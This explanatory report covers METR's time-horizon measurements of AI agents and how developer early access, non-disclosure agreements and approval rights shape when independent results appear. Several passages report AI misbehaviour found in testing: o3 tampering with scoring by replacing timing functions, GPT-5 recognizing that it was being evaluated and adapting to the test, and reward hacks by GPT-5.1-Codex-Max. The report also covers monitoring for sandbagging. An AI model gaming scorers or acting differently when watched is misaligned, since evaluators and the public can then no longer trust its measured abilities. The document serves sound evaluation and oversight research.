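# Early access to AI models and the timeliness of independent time-horizon measurements

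## What a time-horizon measurement is and how one is made

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can do by how long the same tasks take skilled people. An agent is an AI model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR plots the horizons of successive models against the models' release dates, and many people look at that plot for signs that AI progress is speeding up.

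Outsiders cannot run a model before its release unless the developer consents, so the date of an independent measurement depends partly on the developer.

### From task results to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all of them about software. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. METR hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to do the tasks, and used the geometric mean of their successful times. The METR researcher David Rein said in a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR chose the geometric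 mean to keep people who take far longer than others from dominating the estimate. For the 21 tasks without human times, METR used researchers' estimates.

Rein estimated that the timed human attempts at the main task set cost between tens of thousands and low hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR does this timing when it builds a suite, so it need not delay the measurement of a new model. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a suite named Time Horizon 1.1, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on that suite, and a November 2026 update added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

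A new agent attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's human time. METR estimates the other two numbers, h and β, for each agent from its successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero whatever the value of β, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

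A small example, with invented numbers, shows the reading. An agent attempts seven tasks, six times each:

| Human task time | Successes in six runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 73% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 27% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 12% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 5% |

With base-2 logarithms, the best fit has h = 2 hours and β just under 1, so the 50% horizon is two hours. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve passes through 0.8. There, β · (log h − log t) is about 1.39, so t is roughly 45 minutes. Real agents' success falls off more gently than this. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

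*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its current results, corrects several misreadings of the number. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

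The human comparison is also based on someone competent but new to the work, like a new hire. This matters because when Kwa and colleagues timed people on real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

### From horizons to a doubling time

If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms lie on a straight line when one plots them against release dates. The doubling time is the time in which that line rises by one factor of two. For any two models it is

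doubling time = time between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two-hour agent has a successor eight months later with a horizon of eight hours. The horizon has doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months. If a third model arrives six months after the second with a horizon of 32 hours, the doubling time has dropped to three months, and the line on the logarithmic plot bends upward. People say that the series shows acceleration when the doubling time gets shorter in this way. Growth in the number of hours gained each month isn't enough, because that happens even at a constant doubling time.

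METR fits a line through many models rather than comparing pairs, and Rein explained that the trend includes only the best model at a given time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time closer to four months. In September 2025, Rein guessed, with very low confidence, that the four-month trend had replaced the seven-month one. He also thought it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate line segments through 10 or 15 points. Faisal (2026) reports the latest figure, roughly 3.6 months, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news outlet The Information.

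METR watches this number because it worries, as Rein described it, that AI systems might come to do much of the work of AI research, which would make the next systems arrive sooner. AI could then improve faster than developers can check what they have built. A shorter doubling time would be one expected sign of this, but not proof, since higher spending on computing power could also shorten it.

The slope of the trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Many of the likely errors are of this kind. For example, if the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI models, all models look better together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times.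 A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, a possible bias that could change the doubling time.

When looking for acceleration, the most worrying errors are those that affect some models more than others. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that restrains the fitted values. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which flattens the recent end of the trend line, where people look for acceleration. Using human time as the scale also causes a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming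 that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress can therefore look like a burst while the leading models' horizons pass through that range.

### The steps of one evaluation

When a new model becomes available to METR, its researchers first set up access and try to understand how the model behaves. They then run it on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, which come from the set-up and are little evidence of the model's ability. The scaffold may be a general one or a developer's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

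The measurement itself begins only after this, on a separate and larger test set. METR makes six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in all (for the 2025 paper it made eight per task). Each run ends no later than when the agent reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. All the runs should in theory take about a day, but METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

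METR next checks for cheating. An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. Evaluators call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and settle any score changes before the results enter the final analysis. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens, because an agent that ran out would look weaker than it is.

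METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, and is trying to make it faster. The runs should take only a day, so most of the time goes on preparation, repairs and human judgement, which faster servers would do little to speed up.

An unreleased model slows the first step most clearly. METR has to build access controls around it and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface, which no outside users have yet tried at scale. Secrecy adds its own friction. Under the rules that METR (2026) described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved may know about a nonpublic model, down to which company made it and when the evaluation takes place, and they refer to it by a codename. Presumably this also leaves fewer colleagues free to help with debugging or with the review of suspicious runs. METR gives no separate estimate of the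 time this costs. (Openly downloadable models bring a different chore: METR must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks.)

The development set, the 1,000 runs and any restarts need computing resources, which the developer normally provides for an unreleased model. Rein mentioned a limit of about 8 million tokens per run in September 2025, so 1,000 runs would use at most about 8 billion tokens. Most runs on short tasks would need far fewer, and METR may have changed the limit since then. The human review needs the records of the runs but hardly any further use of the model. A few days of access could therefore give METR enough data, provided that the connection works from the start and nothing has to be repeated.

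### Who pays

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and bars donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free model access and what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

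In an older forum post, written as elizabethbarnes, METR's founder Beth Barnes listed the free access among METR's conflicting incentives, along with donations from individual employees of AI companies, which METR then still allowed. The payment rule means a company cannot pressure METR by cutting off fees, but access remains at the company's discretion and can be withdrawn. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that critics have questioned METR's ability to act as a check on Anthropic for this reason. Such cooperation seems common, since METR marked 12 of the 15 model evaluations on its home page in October 2026 as partnerships. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

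### Four dates behind one point

METR's plot gives each model a single date, which Kwa and colleagues define as the day the developer first publicly announced the model. The plot does not show three other dates: when the developer finished training the model, when METR evaluated it, and when METR published the result.

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. METR tests it from 1 to 14 April, the developer releases it on 1 May, and METR publishes its horizon on 22 May. METR plots the model at its release date, 1 May, but on 21 May the plot still doesn't include it, although the developer has had it for 81 days. The three weeks from release to publication are the publication lag. The period before release contributes to the developer's internal lead, which is how far ahead in time its best internal model is of its released models. Early access can let METR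 test a model sooner, but METR publishes horizons only for models that are already public, so early access alone can shorten only the publication lag.

The model METR tests also may not be exactly the one whose release date it plots. During pre-release access, the developer may supply a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, and then continue training the model. In other cases, the original model is no longer available. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time of the 2025 paper, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest available replacements and plotted them at the original release dates.

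Plotting models by release date can distort the doubling time if the wait between training and release changes from one model to the next. A constant wait would shift the whole line later without changing the doubling time. But if a developer finishes two models four months apart, the second with twice the horizon of the first, and releases the first after two months and the second after three, the releases are five months apart. The plot then shows a doubling time of five months, while one based on the dates the models were finished would show four.

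## OpenAI models measured before launch in 2025

OpenAI let METR test models before their public release four times in 2025. Each time, a time horizon was public on or about release day. But METR had only one to three weeks to do the work, sometimes tested versions that OpenAI later changed, and, at least for the later models, needed OpenAI's approval of what it wrote.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Length of METR's access or work | 50% horizon |
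|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February | 7 days | about 30 minutes |
| o3 | 16 April | 15 days | about 1 hour 30 minutes |
| o4-mini | 16 April | the same 15 days | about 1 hour 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 3 weeks | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 2 weeks | 2 hours 42 minutes |

METR updated its task suite before it measured o3, so the GPT-4.5 figure is not directly comparable with the others.

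### GPT-4.5

METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days and tested an earlier checkpoint than the one released to the public. These details come from the model's system card, the testing and safety document that OpenAI published with it (OpenAI, 2025). METR needs at least one to two weeks, so seven days was at the low end of its minimum, and OpenAI described the work as "quick experiments". METR ran the model in a scaffold it had optimized for o1, an earlier OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 does not reason this way, so the scaffold may have suited it badly.

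OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and explained how to read them. METR's results agreed with them, placing GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. This agreement is a useful check on a hurried measurement, although it covers only the results OpenAI shared, because a serious fault in the connection or the scaffold would probably have produced a mismatch.

The 30-minute horizon appeared in OpenAI's system card, with a promise that METR would publish more details later. METR's own log of new measurements has no entry for GPT-4.5. The number mattered little, though, because GPT-4.5 would probably not have counted towards METR's trend. OpenAI reported that the model did worse than o1 on most of its tests of dangerous capabilities.

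### o3 and o4-mini

The early measurement of o3 mattered much more. METR found that o3 and o4-mini were more capable than any other public models and exceeded its projections from earlier trends. OpenAI reported these findings in the models' system card, so anyone looking for acceleration had new evidence of it on the day of release.

OpenAI gave its outside testers both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch, but said METR evaluated earlier checkpoints and that the work took 15 days. The news site The Decoder reported a three-week evaluation. The difference may come from counting days of access rather than days of work.

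METR thought its measurements were probably too low. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR describing the testing time as relatively short and saying that it had tried only simple scaffolds. METR expected more effort to produce higher performance. If it was right, the short testing time made the improvement over earlier models look smaller than it was, and the evidence for acceleration look weaker.

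METR also found reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts. On one task, which involves speeding up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 attempts. In some of these, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored all successful reward hacks as zero.

A model can also distort a measurement by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but cautioned that outputs alone might not reveal it. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning, and OpenAI mentions no such access in its summary.

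### GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR more time and more material to examine. The work took three weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. OpenAI therefore had some version of GPT-5 at least 28 days before the public did.

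OpenAI supplied all the key background information that METR requested. In some of the assessments, it also let METR read the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. METR checked 789 runs with a monitor based on o4-mini and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But when METR's staff read some of the traces by hand, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested and changed its approach to fit the kind of evaluation. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

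The traces also helped METR catch cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases. METR would have counted any successful cheat it missed as a solved task, which would have lengthened the measured time horizon.

OpenAI published GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR judged this consistent with the long-term trend. It worried that the test suite might be running out of tasks hard enough for GPT-5, but it identified at least seven that the model never completed and was confident that those failures were genuine.

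METR's log dates the GPT-5 measurement to 6 August, a day before the release. This was probably not an early disclosure, since METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the assessment to 7 August.

Access three weeks before release was early enough for METR to have a time-horizon measurement ready on release day, but not early enough for every purpose of testing. METR was also looking for risks that arise inside the company, such as theft of the model or its use to speed up AI research. It noted that if it had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed by the time it received access.

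### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a calendar for this evaluation in its report:

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | OpenAI gives METR an early checkpoint |
| 5 | OpenAI adds access with visible reasoning; METR sends its questions about the model |
| 7 | OpenAI supplies a second checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
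| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 | OpenAI releases the model and METR publishes its horizon |

METR collected the main results after the warning of 12 November, which left two days before the preliminary report and a week before release. It made 385 runs on its two main sets of tasks, or about four per task, compared with eight in the 2025 paper. METR doesn't explain the reduction, but lack of time is a plausible reason. If the warning had come a week later, METR would have had to choose between publishing a doubtful number on release day and a better one afterwards.

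Computing resources do not seem to have limited the model's performance, which improved little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. METR allowed up to 32 million, its highest budget so far.

OpenAI gave METR special access to read model reasoning, but this access did not include zero data retention, a guarantee that no copies of the data are kept. METR requires the same guarantee from companies that host openly downloadable models. Its absence may be why METR examined reasoning in only 81 transcripts, none of them from its largest task set. METR hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main runs in future.

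METR also ran out of time to compare scaffolds fully. It wanted to test whether the model would perform better with OpenAI's own product, Codex, than with METR's standard scaffold. Infrastructure problems kept METR from running both on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison was only preliminary. The model's time horizon with Codex was below an hour, which suggested that METR's scaffold was the better choice, but a longer evaluation could have resolved the question.

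A few human judgements in the review for cheating had a large effect on the measured horizon. A monitor flagged 27 of the 385 runs, and METR's reviewers decided that 14 were real reward hacks. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to roughly 2 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5, released 104 days earlier, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If METR had lacked the time for this review and had published the higher number, the doubling time between the two models would have been under five months instead of about 14. The error would have affected METR's fitted trend less, but a reader who looked only at the newest points could have seen a sharp acceleration.

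By contrast, faulty tasks hardly affected the comparison with GPT-5. METR found seven tasks with problems such as ambiguous instructions. Excluding them lengthened the new model's horizon by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's by the same proportion.

METR considered the result on trend. The confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which included the values predicted by both a four-month and a seven-month doubling time. METR added the model to its results again on 3 February 2026, after moving to its larger task suite, so a figure published on release day may later be updated.

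In the report, METR also estimated how capable OpenAI's models might be by April 2026. It assumed that the company could already have been using similarly capable models internally 60 days before this release. METR chose the 60 days without help from OpenAI. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that made METR more confident in its final estimate, an upper bound of 20 hours. Readers did not get that information, so they still could not tell how far ahead OpenAI's internal models were.

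### The agreement and OpenAI's right of approval

According to its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and leave METR's conclusions alone. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

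METR's report on GPT-5 included a similar note. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a forum comment that METR had redacted details and exact wording from OpenAI's answers to its questions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He said that the review had not affected the conclusions or the tone, and the later report includes a similar statement. METR (2026) described the same agreement and approval requirement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

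The non-disclosure agreement mostly affects when METR can publish. METR presumably cannot announce an unreleased model's horizon, however surprising, until OpenAI releases the model. This changes little for METR's public plot, because METR waits for the release anyway. The agreement matters more if OpenAI delays the release by several months or never releases the model.

OpenAI could use its right of approval to delay publication of a time horizon, but would have trouble suppressing it. METR may freely publish anything that depended only on access that has since become public. If OpenAI refused to approve a report on release day, METR could run its tasks on the released model and publish the horizon without the confidential material. At METR's usual speed this would take at least one to two weeks, and the result would describe the model people use. OpenAI could still block publication of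 evidence about how far to trust the number, such as signs of sandbagging in reasoning traces that the public cannot see.

METR reports no such refusal in its accounts of 2025. It also defends the review, on the grounds that a developer that could not protect its technical secrets would have reason to share fewer of them. This seems sound to me for the time horizons, but readers have only METR's word that the informal understanding held. Another developer, or later management at OpenAI, might use the same right differently.

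### The assurance checklist

The questions that METR sent OpenAI are what METR calls an assurance checklist. It introduced the checklist with GPT-5 because tests alone cannot show whether a model could have done better. OpenAI's answers, as published in summary, included these:

- Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities in the model.
- Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces.
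- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend that OpenAI expected from the growth in computing power used for training.
- OpenAI knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI changed its last answer slightly, saying it had shared any such techniques or tools with METR. It also said it did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company.

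These answers help show whether a measured horizon is close to the model's real ability or only a lower bound, but they are not used to calculate it. METR reported that the GPT-5 answers raised its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it assumed the answers were true without independently verifying them. If OpenAI had overlooked a better way of running the model, the horizon would have been too low and the checklist would not have revealed it.

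The checklist can save time, because an evaluator who trusts the answers can skip some experiments, but slow answers can delay the evaluation. In November 2025, OpenAI took five days to answer the most critical questions, half of the ten days between METR's first access and its preliminary report.

### The dispute over shortened testing

In April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarized in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The account attributed the cut to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. One current tester called the change reckless.

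A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, considered it bad practice to release a different model from the one testers had evaluated. OpenAI replied, according to The Decoder, that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, the head of OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

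METR's own record fits part of the criticism. It had only seven days with GPT-4.5, and it evaluated earlier checkpoints of both GPT-4.5 and o3. But its testing time then increased to 15 days for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5. METR's remark about the short time for o3 was also misunderstood. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* includes a correction of 27 April clarifying that METR had not meant that it had less time for o3 than for o1.

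METR's testing of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also short, with most of the reported work done in a single week, according to miclchen's compilation. This supports the argument from competition. A developer that holds back a finished model for an extra month gives its rivals that month, and no law in the United States or Britain then required them to wait too.

Security is another reason to keep access windows short. Each outside user of an unreleased model adds another way its existence or abilities could leak, and the risk grows with time. METR's secrecy rules and the non-disclosure agreement reduce that risk, so the risk is a better reason to choose evaluators carefully than to give a trusted one a week instead of three.

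A stronger argument is that developers often keep improving a model until shortly before its release, so earlier access may only give the evaluator an older checkpoint. METR's first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was out of date after three days. If METR had received that checkpoint a month earlier, it would still have had to repeat the main runs in the week before release.

Earlier access would still have been useful. METR used failed runs from an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to look for broken tasks, and with more time, it could also have finished comparing scaffolds on that checkpoint. Most of this preparation carries over to a nearly identical final model. An evaluator could therefore do most of its work on an early checkpoint and leave only the main runs and the review for cheating to the end. It could still publish on release day if the developer stopped changing the model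 about a week before launch.

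## Models measured weeks after launch, or not at all

Outside OpenAI's 2025 early-access arrangements, METR usually publishes a model's time horizon some weeks after release. Each lag in the table runs from the developer's release date to the date METR logged adding the model to its results.

| Model (developer) | Release | Entry in METR's log | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
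| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
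| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

The median lag is 25 days. METR also logged gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.1 one day after release, DeepSeek-R1 after 45 days and DeepSeek-V3 after 183 days. Adding these four models doesn't change the median. Also adding the four OpenAI models in the log that had results by release day lowers it to 15 days.

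The older dates are approximate. METR opened its current results page on 6 February 2026, so it may have reconstructed some earlier log entries. It announced Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes on X on 9 October 2025, ten days after release, but the log entry is dated one day after release. METR's paper of 19 March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23 days after release and 16 days before the log entry. Using these two dates instead lowers the median in the table from 25 days to 23.

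Some measured models have no log entry. METR announced an 80-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4 on 1 July 2025, 40 days after the model's release. It also published a 39-minute horizon for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The log gives no access dates either, so it doesn't show which models METR could use before release or how much of each lag METR spent on the measurement.

### When METR publishes, and what it chooses to measure

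METR's policy is to publish a time horizon for every model it measures, once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It does not promise to measure every model, because its capacity is limited, and it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own. It also measures some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

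METR does not publish results in the order models are released. Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, but METR published the Opus 4.5 result 46 days earlier. METR said at the time that it was still evaluating other recent models. The Opus 4.5 result was about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest horizon METR had yet recorded, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Readers looking for signs of faster progress therefore got an important result first.

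A change of task suite probably added to the wait for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. METR announced Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026 and logged the two models on 3 and 4 February. On the new suite, METR's horizon estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two GPT-4 versions. If METR had published results for the two new models on the old suite in January, it would have had to replace them within weeks. Waiting would therefore have been reasonable, although METR does not say that this was the reason.

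The delay seems to have had little effect on at least one forecast. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, because METR had not yet published one for GPT-5.2, which had been out for 34 days. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) considered her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. GPT-5.2's horizon turned out to be about six hours, so knowing it in January would hardly have changed her starting point.

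METR must be able to stand behind an estimate, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. METR's David Rein warned readers on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Anthropic released Opus 4.6 56 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The low end of the interval would mean no progress between the two models, while the high end would mean that the horizon was doubling about every 16 days.

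According to Cotra, the noise arises because the suite has few very long tasks and METR more often has to guess how long people would take on them. More staff time could help with both problems by letting METR build longer tasks and time people on them, but earlier access to a model would not.

### Three missing models

On 2 September 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR had added no model to the log since 8 May. METR gives general reasons for such gaps but does not say which reason applies to which model.

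Lack of access cannot be the whole explanation for GPT-5.5, because METR had the model and staff who could test it, but used them to study whether AI can speed up AI research. The experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, was meant to estimate the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI agents start to cost more than people for the same improvement. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that skilled people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gained.

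The limits of the task suite may also explain why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are missing. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1, and added a notice saying so in May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. If a newer model also passed 16 hours, METR might have had a measurement but considered it too unreliable to publish. Such gaps would be a problem for a series used to track acceleration, because the strongest models would be the most likely to be missing. Grok 4.3 may instead be missing because METR gave it lower priority.

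In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models. It is unclear whether these filled any of the three gaps.

Others have estimated the missing horizons from other tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Among the models METR had measured, five more points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index. He estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

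Such conversions are quick, but they are a poor substitute for a new measurement. They rely on the relation between index and horizon staying the same as it was for older models, which a new measurement would test. They also can't give independent evidence of acceleration, since any speed-up in the converted horizons comes from the index. When the index is Anthropic's own, readers depend on Anthropic for the information that METR's measurements were supposed to check.

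### Models that are never released

If a developer never releases a model, METR's condition for publishing its horizon is never met. Early access would then help METR learn about the model, but would not by itself add that horizon to the public plot.

A model can be measured independently even if its release is restricted. METR published a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but offered only to selected organisations. Other models stay inside the company, perhaps because they are too dangerous or expensive to offer to customers, or because a better one will soon be ready. The developer can still use such a model to write code and run experiments, so it may speed up AI research although outsiders have no measurement of it.

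If the developer later releases a successor, the public plot can catch up despite the missing model, because the successor's time horizon will include the progress made in between. If the developer stops releasing its best models, the plot will keep showing weaker ones and could look flat while progress inside the company is speeding up.

Unreleased models have already changed how some people read the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three at Anthropic, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. There was also an unreleased model from 2022. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says he thinks the internal models rule out an argument that someone looking only at public models could make, that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise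 no change of pace.

This information became public through a special investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not the regular time-horizon series. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. A developer can therefore make an exception for unreleased models, but it still controls how much evidence readers see.

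### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot keep METR from testing it after release or make access conditional on approval of the report. Even if the developer withdraws the version METR tested, copies remain available.

METR does need a hosting company that runs the model reliably and correctly. A host might compress the model to save memory, or mishandle the commands the model uses to call its tools. The agent could then fail tasks that the original model would have completed, making its measured horizon too short. METR has to find such faults before it can trust the results.

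The host must also offer zero data retention, because METR keeps many of its tasks private. If a host stored the tasks and they ended up in training data, later models could learn the solutions before being tested. Their measured horizons would be too long, and because the error would affect new models more than old ones, it could look like acceleration. The requirement can delay METR's measurements, but dropping it could make the whole series less reliable.

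Even with these obstacles, METR logged Kimi K2 Thinking 13 days after launch, sooner than most of the closed models in the table. DeepSeek-V3 took 183 days, and METR added it on the same day as several models from the Chinese developer Qwen. Low priority seems a more likely reason for the six-month wait than the search for a host.

METR fits its trend only to the best model at each time, so such delays matter little for the acceleration series as long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If an open-weight model took the lead, a slow search for a suitable host would delay a result that belongs in the trend, and better terms of access would not shorten that delay.

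### How much of the wait is due to access

The shorter lags were 11 days for Grok 4, 13 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and 15 each for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. These are close to the minimum of one to two weeks that METR says a measurement takes. If METR began these measurements around release day, earlier access could have removed most of the lag.

The longer lags are harder to explain by a lack of access. If the measurement work takes two weeks, that leaves 11 days of the median lag and nine weeks of Gemini 3 Pro's, during which METR could normally have used these models as a customer. Technical problems may have caused some of the remaining delay, but much of it was probably spent waiting for METR's staff to become available.

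The dates in the log fit this explanation, since they seem to depend more on METR's schedule than on the developers'. METR logged Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on successive days, although they were released 23 days apart. It logged GPT-5.4 five days before Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks before GPT-5.4.

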